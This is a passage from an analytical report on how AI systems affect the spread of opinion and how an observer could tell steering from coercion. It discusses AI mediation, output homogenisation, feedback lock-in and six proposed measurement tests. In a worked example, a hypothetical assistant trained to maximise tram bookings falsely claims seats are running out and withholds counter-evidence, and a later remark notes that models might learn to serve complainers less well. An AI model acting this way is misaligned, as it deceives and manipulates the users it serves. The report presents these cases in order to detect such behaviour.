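Still, the proposal would achieve little unless people's extrapolated wishes agreed on a good deal. Someone would also have to choose how to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough, and could easily mistake their own culture's assumptions for everyone's. Even a perfect extrapolation would show only what people would agree to, not that they have agreed. If the AI overruled a resident's objection on the grounds that a wiser version of her wouldn't object, she could fairly say that nobody had persuaded her. Leibo and colleagues seem wrong about what Yudkowsky assumed, but right about the danger of acting on an ideal agreement over actual people's objections.

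### When everyone has to follow the same rule

People who permanently disagree can still live under uniform rules. Leibo and colleagues point to traffic laws, which let strangers with different destinations share a road, and to courts, whose rulings people often accept even when they lose. Neither requires drivers or litigants to share the same values.

Coordination is the simplest reason for such rules. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI systems that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, while the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system did its job well. A rule against phantom bookings would help nearly everyone, but only if it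 bound all the systems, because a system that stopped making them on its own would lose its users' tables to the others.

A second reason to require uniformity is to prevent harm. Mill thought people should be free to write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Only the immediate danger differs between the two cases. Similarly, every AI system can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without anyone having to agree about politics or religion. Leibo and colleagues allow this, since they want the company that supplies a base model to keep basic safety limits that communities can't remove.

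Some uniform rules override a community's way of life. Leibo and colleagues mention how the American federal government enforced desegregation after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. That was coercion, and many white Southerners never agreed with it, but the alternative was to let one community's norms deny other people an equal education. So even when communities live by different norms, someone still has to decide what a community may do to the people who live in it.

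### Uniform conduct, free belief

Locke judged laws that regulate conduct but affect belief by whether their purpose was civil or religious. If a man may kill a calf at home for dinner, he may kill it in church as a sacrifice. But if disease has destroyed so many cattle that the country needs to rebuild its herds, the ruler may forbid everyone to slaughter calves for any purpose, even though this also stops the sacrifice. Likewise, a ruler may order parents to wash their infants to prevent disease, but may not order them to have the infants baptised.

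The US Supreme Court decided almost the same case in 1993. Hialeah, Florida, had banned ritual animal sacrifice after a Santería church announced plans to open there, although residents could still kill animals for many other reasons. The Court struck down the ban. A law can pass Locke's test by applying to everyone and still burden some people much more than others. During a temporary ban on slaughter, most people would only go without some veal, while the worshippers would be unable to perform their ritual. A ruler could exploit this difference, and Locke warned against using the public good as a pretext for oppressing a church.

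The cap on car trips passes the test if it applies to all drivers and exists to clear the roads. But the assistant would go beyond regulating conduct if it made residents tick a box saying they support clean air before it booked them a tram ticket. It should help a resident write a letter attacking the cap as readily as it books her ticket.

Locke thought that someone whose conscience forbids what a law requires should refuse to do it and accept the punishment, though he added that people have no duty to obey a law that imposes a religion. This kind of refusal gives a dissenter a public way to object. Nobody can disobey an assistant that has no slots left, so the council needs to provide another way to register a refusal, such as an appeal that can change the rule.

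### Tolerating the intolerant

Locke himself set limits to toleration. He excluded people who won't accept a duty to tolerate others, because he thought they wanted toleration only until they were strong enough to seize power. He also excluded churches whose members owe allegiance to a foreign ruler, and most readers have taken this to mean Catholics. Finally, he excluded atheists because he thought their oaths were worthless.

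His mistake about atheists was to infer how they would behave from what they believed, without any evidence that they had broken promises. Millions of atheists have since kept their contracts and told the truth in court.

Later philosophers have mostly asked for evidence of danger before restricting the intolerant. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that unlimited tolerance would let the intolerant destroy tolerance. But he would suppress them only when argument and public opinion can't keep them in check, as when they answer arguments with "fists or pistols". Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that an intolerant sect has no grounds to complain if others restrict it, but that they should restrict it only when they have good reason to fear for their own security or for free institutions.

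This gives a government reason to act against a group that is arming itself, but not against one that merely praises intolerance. Cases in between are harder, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A government also stands to gain from calling its critics intolerant, so someone else should check the claim.

### Two governments and what AI models say

China and the United States have both made demands about the values that AI models express.

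China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. Among other things, the measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. A technical document from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of one set of questions, which it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't comply just by making its model avoid politics.

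The American order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

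| | China's measures | The US order |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies to** | Services offered to the public | Models sold to federal agencies |
| **Does it forbid?** | Yes, certain content | Not outside federal contracts |
| **Does it penalise?** | Yes, with warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws | A vendor in breach can lose the contract and owe the cost of removing its model |
| **Does it pay?** | No | Yes, through the contract |

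China's demand is a threat by any ordinary baseline. A company that refuses loses access to the public, and authorities can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. Some of the banned content, such as incitement to terrorism, would be illegal in most countries because of the harm it does. But the duty to uphold official values concerns opinions themselves, and would fail Locke's test just as a law requiring baptism would.

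For a company with no federal contract, the American demand is an offer. It can refuse and keep selling the same model to everyone else. Existing suppliers are in a less clear position, because the order also directed agencies to revise current contracts where practicable. A supplier that stood to lose income it was counting on faced a threat, relative to what it had expected, much like a state that stood to lose existing Medicaid funds. Whether it had a reasonable alternative to complying depends on how much of its business was with the government.

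Requiring neutrality doesn't make the order neutral, even as an offer. A government may reasonably refuse to buy a model that lectures its staff, but when it decides which contested views count as dogma, it takes a side in the kind of disagreement that Rawls thought would persist among reasonable people. The effect could also spread beyond federal offices if companies find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers than to keep a separate version for the government.

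Neither demand penalises ordinary users for what they believe. They differ most in what a dissatisfied user can do. An American who dislikes the answers of a model built to federal terms can use another one. Someone in mainland China can switch companies too, but every service lawfully open to the public must meet the same requirement.

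## What AI systems do to the spread of opinion

Governments can restrict what AI models say, but a population's opinions can also become more alike without any rule or threat. People may find the same argument convincing, copy one another, or all consult the same source. An AI system could contribute because somebody built it to help people agree, or as a side effect of doing something else, such as finishing people's sentences.

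### Measuring variety

Suppose residents of the invented city rate the cap on car trips from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). The table shows three possible distributions of their ratings, as percentages of residents.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating | Effective number of opinions | Average gap between two residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
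| Bunched | 5 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Split | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number comes from Shannon entropy, a common measure of variety. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Entropy, *H*, is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all the opinions are equally common. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the number of equally common opinions that would have the same variety. In the bunched city, *H* is about 1.01, which corresponds to about 2.7 opinions.

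If residents went from evenly spread to bunched, the average would stay at 3, and a poll that reported only averages would not show the change. An assistant could cause this without taking sides. Suppose it always gives a balanced answer, scored 3, and each resident moves a fraction *k* of the way toward that answer. A resident at *x* moves to *x* + *k*(3 − *x*), so the gap between any two residents shrinks to (1 − *k*) times its original size while the average stays the same. An auditor who checked the assistant for political bias would find none.

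Entropy doesn't measure how far apart opinions are. The split city has the lowest effective number, but its residents disagree most. A fall in entropy can therefore mean that people are coming together or that they are dividing into camps, and we need something like the average gap to tell which.

### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is a system designed to help people agree. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

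1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The researchers had trained it on rankings by earlier participants.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the drafts that did best. The members then rank these themselves, which decides the winner.
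5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The way the system counts votes can favour a compromise. Suppose five residents consider three drafts: keep the cap, keep it with exemptions for carers, or scrap it. Two rank them in that order, and two in the opposite order. Only the fifth puts the exemptions first, but that draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins.

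Altogether 5,734 adults in the UK took part, most recruited online. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were somewhat longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so we can't infer that the machine would beat a professional.

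Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the difference between the percentages of members on the two sides. If four members agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the score is 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In 75 further groups, members only read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement didn't change, so the narrowing didn't come just from learning what the others thought. It may not have needed an AI either, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement in the rounds that human mediators won.

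In groups that disagreed at the start, the minority averaged 29 per cent of members. Minority opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, judging by a computer analysis of the wording. Although the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their share of the weight, members moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

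The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. Its groups all discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. The researchers found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, for instance, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Groups would move in the same direction if the better arguments won, but also if a single machine had pushed them all that way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned to one side, and found no significant relationship.

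Nobody threatened the participants, and they knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Their agreement seems about as free as it can be under deliberate steering, but it would be less free if a council made people use the mediator or quietly trained it to prefer statements that suited the council.

### Endorsing a statement and settling a conflict

The Habermas Machine searches for statements that people will endorse, but endorsing a statement may not settle what divides them. All five residents might endorse "The city should cut traffic while protecting people who need their cars", but they would still have to decide whether a parent on the way to a nursery needs a car.

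*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism from the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom to communicate that deliberation is supposed to involve. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Leibo and colleagues would add that people with incompatible values need ways to manage their conflict more than they need agreement. A mediator that can't distinguish such a conflict from a misunderstanding may produce agreeable wording when people need a vote or a bargain.

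The system's designers can reply that a group statement may describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They also concede that the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can get a misinformed statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that in a much larger group, the search for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest a method that nobody has yet shown to work, which is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each, and then combine the tables in stages so that people can inspect the statements along the way.

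Participants also never talk to one another. This makes it easier to be frank, but a group may agree on a text without building the trust it needs to carry out a policy. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since a mediator that works in seconds still has to wait for people to read and write. But if the representatives agreed, the people they represented might not have changed their minds, or even know the arguments.

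AI can also improve political conversations without bringing opinions closer together. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online political argument an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same.

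### Similar answers from different models

People who use ordinary chatbots haven't asked for help in reaching agreement. But if every chatbot gives much the same answer, switching between them won't expose people to many new ideas.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, then used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate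 your iPhone with our".

Most people would probably describe an iPhone case in fairly similar ways too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests instead, which have a similarity score of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even though the setting was meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the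 original comparison implied.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 per cent included a river. Among answers that offered just one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river and a handful of rarer metaphors shared the rest, so the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. People have used the river metaphor widely since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by collecting answers from people online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

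### From similar text to similar beliefs

Similar outputs from AI systems narrow the spread of opinion only if people adopt what they read. For example, a million people could read that time is a river without changing what they believe about time.

AI-assisted text can also mislead readers about what people believe. If 1,000 residents used the same assistant to write to the council about the cap, their letters might sound alike even when their reasons differed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that an assistant's help systematically changes how readers perceive writers and their views. A councillor reading the letters might therefore see more agreement than there was.

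An AI writing assistant can change the writer's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant's suggestions affected the opinions these people expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

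Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, support this result. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about public issues with a biased autocomplete tool. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved toward the tool's position, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions. The shift was larger than when people just read a list of similar arguments, and warning people that the tool was biased didn't prevent it.

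*Reactive Writers* offers a plausible explanation, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. A writer who sees a suggested ending to her sentence starts reacting to the assistant's idea before she has developed her own. She would have more time to decide what she thinks if she were reading a leaflet.

Still, these experiments show that opinionated assistants can move people's opinions, which can happen without narrowing the range of opinion. The researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured average attitudes. If everyone used the same assistant, its pull toward a single position would shrink the gaps between people, as in the earlier calculation. But if half the city used an assistant that opposed the cap and the other half used one that favoured it, residents could end up further apart.

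### Feedback between models and users

People and AI systems can also influence each other, because developers train models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them the judgement of an AI system that had learned from biased human answers and amplified the bias. When the system disagreed with them, participants changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time, and they became more biased.

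*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such a loop could lock a whole population into a false belief. In its model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate a number, such as how many minutes the cap saves. Each person keeps getting new but imprecise evidence. The system combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though their own earlier estimates went into it. They therefore count the same evidence twice and grow more confident, and the system then learns from their inflated confidence.

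Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the system's. If everyone becomes one unit more confident, the system becomes (*N* − 1)λ₁ units more confident, and (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units come back to each person. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain never to settle on the true value, because the echo outgrows the new evidence. At 1 or below, it eventually gets the answer right. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 each way give exactly 1, so anything above that is enough for lock-in.

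A group that never reaches the exact truth may still get close, which makes the result less alarming. Suppose each person's first estimate is typically off by 10 minutes, and the errors are independent. The average of 100 estimates is then typically off by 1 minute, so a group that locked in early might not be far wrong. It would do much worse if everyone had started with the same mistake. In the model, the AI system also has no evidence of its own, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows.

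The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each with an opinion on a question from Reddit. Another copy summarised the opinions and acted as a trusted authority. On all four questions tested, the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that the loop can run in ordinary language. However, the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority, and people may be harder to convince than copies of one model.

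The evidence from real users is mixed. Researchers examined WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, and measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

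Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may lead people to use the chatbot for different tasks. The messages also show only what people brought up with a chatbot, so someone who stopped asking it about religion may have kept the same faith.

### Three ways to keep variety

AI developers could also try to preserve variety. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways a model might reflect people's different values. Suppose 60 per cent of residents support the cap and 40 per cent oppose it, and someone asks a model whether the city should keep it.

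- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the range of views that a public considers acceptable.)
- A steerable model adopts whichever point of view the user asks for, such as that of a disabled driver.
- A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population. If many people ask, it supports the cap in 60 per cent of its answers and opposes it in 40 per cent.

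In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They scored each model by the share of distinct viewpoints it covered. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a maximum of 1.

In the persuasion experiments, models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. They are less good at taking on a whole outlook. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) found that many models could move only a limited distance from their default personality, and moved more easily in some directions than in others. Asking for originality can also make answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to pick something other than the usual metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of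 classifiable answers, though the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

Matching a population's spread of opinion may be hardest, because the training that makes models helpful seems to work against it. Sorensen and colleagues found that models often matched the spread of survey answers less closely after this training than before. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Nicole Meister and colleagues found that models could describe a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they could reproduce it in their own answers. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so current ones may do better.

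Each approach would have drawbacks even if it worked perfectly. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable enough for an Overton-pluralistic model to include, and people who all read the same balanced summary might still move toward the middle of the views it presents. A steerable model may just tell people what they already think. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and in their mathematical model even a single user can become locked into a belief.

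A model that matched the population would not exaggerate the majority. If a model always gave the majority's answer, the effective number of opinions in its output would be 1, compared with 1.96 among the residents. But a resident who asked the matching model for advice would get an answer picked more or less at random from the residents' opinions. That would suit a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but would make very little sense for someone who wants to know whether the cap is a good idea.

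### Is anyone to blame when opinion narrows?

Some narrowing of opinion is good. If residents disagree about when the last tram leaves and then look it up, their opinions become less varied and nobody loses anything. We should be more worried when people come to agree about religion or the purpose of the city's roads without having heard much from the other side.

A community can lose something valuable without anyone being at fault. A regional dialect can die out because parents teach their children the national language to help them find work. No parent wrongs anybody, even though many people in the community valued the dialect. Similarly, each resident of a city may have a good reason to use the best assistant available, even if the city would hear more arguments if people used several. Mill opposed censorship partly because it harms people who never hear an argument they might have accepted.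 Such people bear most of the loss here too, but they can hardly blame their neighbours for choosing a good assistant.

The company that runs the assistant is in a different position, because a single decision it makes affects everyone. It can't be blamed for an effect nobody could have foreseen. But suppose its engineers notice that the assistant gives a million residents the same two arguments about the cap, and that a short instruction would produce a wider range of equally good ones. If they leave the assistant unchanged because nobody has complained, the company is at least negligent, even though it has coerced nobody and never meant to steer anyone. Its responsibility is greater if residents have no other assistant to use, and smaller if the only remedy would make the answers less accurate.

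Jørgensen's view of power goes further, since she thinks restrictions can be unfair even if nobody imposed them. That gives a public body a reason to act even when it can't find anyone to blame. It could, for example, pay for a second assistant or require the first to present opposing arguments. But a public body that tries to keep opinion varied is also steering the population, and it would need the authority to decide which disagreements are worth preserving.

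## How an observer could tell steering from coercion

A public body worried about narrowing opinion, or a resident who suspects the council of doing more than persuading her, first has to find out what the assistant does to people who refuse, try to leave, object or ask awkward questions. Counting cars or measuring how varied opinion is won't tell them this.

Six measurements would cover most of what an observer needs to tell steering from coercion. They are based on distinctions that philosophers, economists and experimenters have drawn, but the set is new to this report, and nobody has tested the six together.

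### Six measurements

The refusal test checks whether refusing leaves someone worse off than a baseline. An observer needs the council's rules and its payment records from before and after the refusal. The observer should use two baselines, what residents had come to expect and what the law entitles them to, and report both results if they disagree. A refuser who ends up below these baselines faces a threat. Averages can hide this, because a €60 deduction that applies only to the third of drivers who claim a benefit averages €20 across all drivers. If the assistant has removed an option, nobody can refuse, so the observer has to work out how much worse off this leaves the people who would have chosen it.

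The exit test measures everything someone would have to give up or endure to get out of the system's reach, including the loss of whatever the best alternative lacks. Timing volunteers as they go through the whole process of leaving may reveal obstacles that aren't in the written rules. Difficulty leaving shows that people depend on the system. That makes a threat harder to refuse, but it doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong.

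In the disclosure test, researchers tell a random group of users how and why the system is influencing them, and leave another group uninformed. They then divide the effect on the informed group by the effect on the uninformed one. A result near 1 means that the influence doesn't depend on secrecy, while a result near 0 suggests covert manipulation. A result moderately below 1 is hard to interpret, because some people resist when they learn that anyone is trying to influence them. The researchers need permission to run the experiment and someone who knows what the system is doing. Results from one population also may not hold for another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India, so a city would have to test its own residents.

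In the escalation test, an observer checks whether pressure rises when someone keeps refusing. A €5 road charge costs the same on the tenth morning as on the first, whereas Elizabeth I's parliaments went from fining people a shilling for missing church to exiling them. The observer needs the schedule of penalties and logs of what the assistant did after each refusal, and should count messages as well as charges, since nagging is also pressure. Rising pressure suggests that the council wants to end refusal, not just charge for the harm it does. But courts also punish repeat offenders more severely, so the observer still has to consider what the offence is.

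The objection test uses a register of complaints and their outcomes to check whether objections ever win an exemption or change the goal. It detects power that nobody can contest, which is a defect in a body's authority even if the body coerces no one. The raw success rate is nearly useless because a council can raise it by giving way on trivial complaints. It would be better for an independent panel to read a random sample without knowing the outcomes, pick out the complaints with merit, and count how many of those succeeded.

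Finally, the counter-evidence test checks whether people can get the case against the target when they ask for it. Opponents of the cap list their strongest points, an independent checker removes any that are false, and testers with ordinary accounts ask the assistant for the arguments against the cap and for the tram's drawbacks. The score is the share of the remaining points that the assistant supplies. A low score indicates manipulation by omission, which is how Waldron thought a government could change beliefs without penalising believers. The test doesn't measure what the assistant volunteers, which matters because most people will never ask for the opposing case.

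### The penalty assistant and the coaching assistant

Suppose the council is choosing between two versions of its assistant. Each cuts peak-hour car trips from 200,000 to 160,000.

The penalty assistant takes €60 off the monthly child or housing benefit of anyone who keeps driving at peak hours. The deduction rises by €30 for each further month, up to €150. The council has published the rules, and residents can apply for an exemption. A third of regular drivers claim one of these benefits, and the entire drop in peak-hour trips comes from them.

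The coaching assistant penalises nobody, and a driver who wants a car slot gets one at the usual price. But its developers trained it to maximise tram bookings, and it has learned to say that tram seats are running out when they aren't. It also doesn't mention delays, and it brings up the tram late in the evening, when people are tired.

| Measurement | Penalty assistant | Coaching assistant |
|---|---|---|
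| Refuser compared with baseline, first month | −€60 | €0 |
| Cost of exit, first year | €2,400 | €180 |
| Share of the effect that survives disclosure | 102% | 35% |
| Pressure as refusals continue | €60 a month, rising to €150 | One message before each booking |
| Objections with merit that succeeded | 45 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| Counterpoints supplied on request | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The exit figure for the penalty assistant applies to a parent who receives €200 a month in child benefit and can escape the deductions only by giving it up. She won't give up €2,400 a year, because she would lose less by driving all year, which would bring €1,620 in deductions, and less still by switching to the tram, which she values at €480 less than the car. A resident can leave the coaching assistant for a rival travel service as cheaply as Lena could.

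For the disclosure test, the council explains the system fully to 5,000 regular drivers and compares them with 5,000 uninformed ones. We can assume that nearly all would drive if nobody steered them. Under either system, 20 per cent of the uninformed drivers leave the car at home. Among informed drivers, 20.4 per cent do so under the penalty assistant and 7 per cent under the coaching assistant. With groups of this size, chance alone often produces a difference of half a point, but not one of 13 points.

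On these figures, the penalty assistant coerces people, because those who refuse fall below both baselines, lose more the longer they hold out, and can't realistically leave. Whether the council may use it is a separate question. In the scheme's favor, the rules are public, three-quarters of the objections with merit succeed, and an elected majority might have voted for it. But the council should drop it, because the whole burden of clearing the roads falls on parents and people who need help with their rent, and the council could charge every driver a flat fee instead.

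The coaching assistant doesn't coerce residents, since they can refuse without penalty and leave with little difficulty, but it does manipulate them. Nearly two-thirds of its effect disappears once they know what it is doing, and it withholds most of the evidence against the tram even when they ask. The council should stop the manipulation too and accept a smaller result. If informed drivers are a fair guide, honest advice would remove about 14,000 trips instead of 40,000.

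Each assistant does badly on three of the six measurements, so a council that added up the results would rate them equally. From the total alone, it couldn't tell that one threatens people and the other deceives them, problems that need different remedies.

Using just one test would be worse. The penalty assistant passes the disclosure test because a threat works only on people who know about it. The coaching assistant passes the refusal test because refusing it leaves people no worse off. It also passes the exit test, but residents who don't know it is misleading them have no reason to leave. Even the refusal and disclosure tests together would miss some one-sided information. The judge in the prosecutor example knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation, lost nothing by acquitting, and still convicted 30 innocent people. An observer would have found the problem only by asking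 for the forensic tests that the prosecutor chose not to order.

Results from real systems will mostly be less clear. If refusing costs €5 and 80 per cent of the effect remains after people are told about the steering, no agreed threshold settles whether it is coercion. The measurements would still narrow the argument to whether €5 is too much for the people who pay it.

### People who hide their views

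People sometimes misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that this can keep an unpopular arrangement in place for years, because people see each other's apparent support. Preference falsification would distort the objection test in particular, since a resident who fears losing her child benefit won't complain about the assistant that pays it.

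An example adapted from *Now Out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the East European revolutions, shows how misleading silence can be. Ten residents all dislike the cap, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first resident speaks up, but one objector isn't enough to prompt anyone else, so an observer counts one objector in ten. If one of the residents with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly bolder and her threshold drops to 1, she joins the first. Two objectors are enough to prompt the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting, even though what these people think has hardly changed.

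Anonymous surveys help if people trust the anonymity, but they may not trust it if the council's assistant asks the questions. A list experiment protects them better. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I oppose the cap". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.55, about 45 per cent of residents oppose the cap, although nobody has revealed their own view. If only 30 per cent admit to opposing it when asked directly, roughly 15 per cent of residents are hiding their view.

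This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for a direct question put to all 2,000. Reducing it to 2 points would take almost 40,000 people. The list experiment also fails to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because an answer of five reveals that each one is true of her.

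List experiments don't always uncover much hidden dissent. Timothy Frye and three other political scientists used them in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). That suggests most of the stated support was sincere. But a list experiment can only uncover hidden opinions, not how people came to hold them, so the result doesn't show how Russians would have felt about Putin with a free press.

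### People who stop wanting what they can't have

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't get. A resident who hasn't had a car slot for three years may sincerely say that she never much liked driving. An anonymous survey won't reveal this change, because she isn't hiding her opinion.

As people's preferences adapt to a restrictive system, it looks better on both the refusal test and the exit test, so a ban appears more harmless the longer it lasts. Suppose Lena used to value driving at €40 a month more than the tram, and now values it at only €10 more. Her measured loss from a ban on driving falls from €480 a year to €120. Leaving for the rival would cost her €180, so she now seems better off staying.

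An observer can reduce the problem by recording what people value before the restriction begins. It also helps to give some residents, chosen by lot, their option back for several months without penalty. Elster thought that a preference someone has merely adapted to her circumstances tends to change back when her options widen, while one learned from experience tends to last. If Lena starts driving again within a fortnight, she had probably resigned herself to the tram.

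If she keeps taking the tram, the result is harder to interpret. She may have discovered that she likes reading on the way to work, or she may have sold her car and forgotten what she used to enjoy about driving. After a few months, an observer also can't tell what she would have wanted if she had never lived under the restriction. And some adaptation is healthy, since people who keep longing for things they can't have are not obviously freer than people who move on.

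### Penalties that nobody has paid

A threat that everyone obeys leaves no record of punishment. In the stag hunt, a fine kept both hunters cooperating without either of them paying it. If every driver who claims a benefit gave up the car as soon as the council announced the penalty assistant, payment records would show no one losing money for refusing.

The observer has to read the standing rules as well as the records. These rules include the published schedule and the software's settings, along with who can change those settings and how quickly. If the council's engineers can cut off a household's benefits overnight, the observer should report that even if the engineers have never done it. This inspection will miss unwritten understandings. It may also miss what a model has learned in training, such as being less helpful to people who complain, because that wouldn't appear in any rulebook.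 Testers can look for this with pairs of accounts that differ only in whether the user complains, but they can't try every situation.

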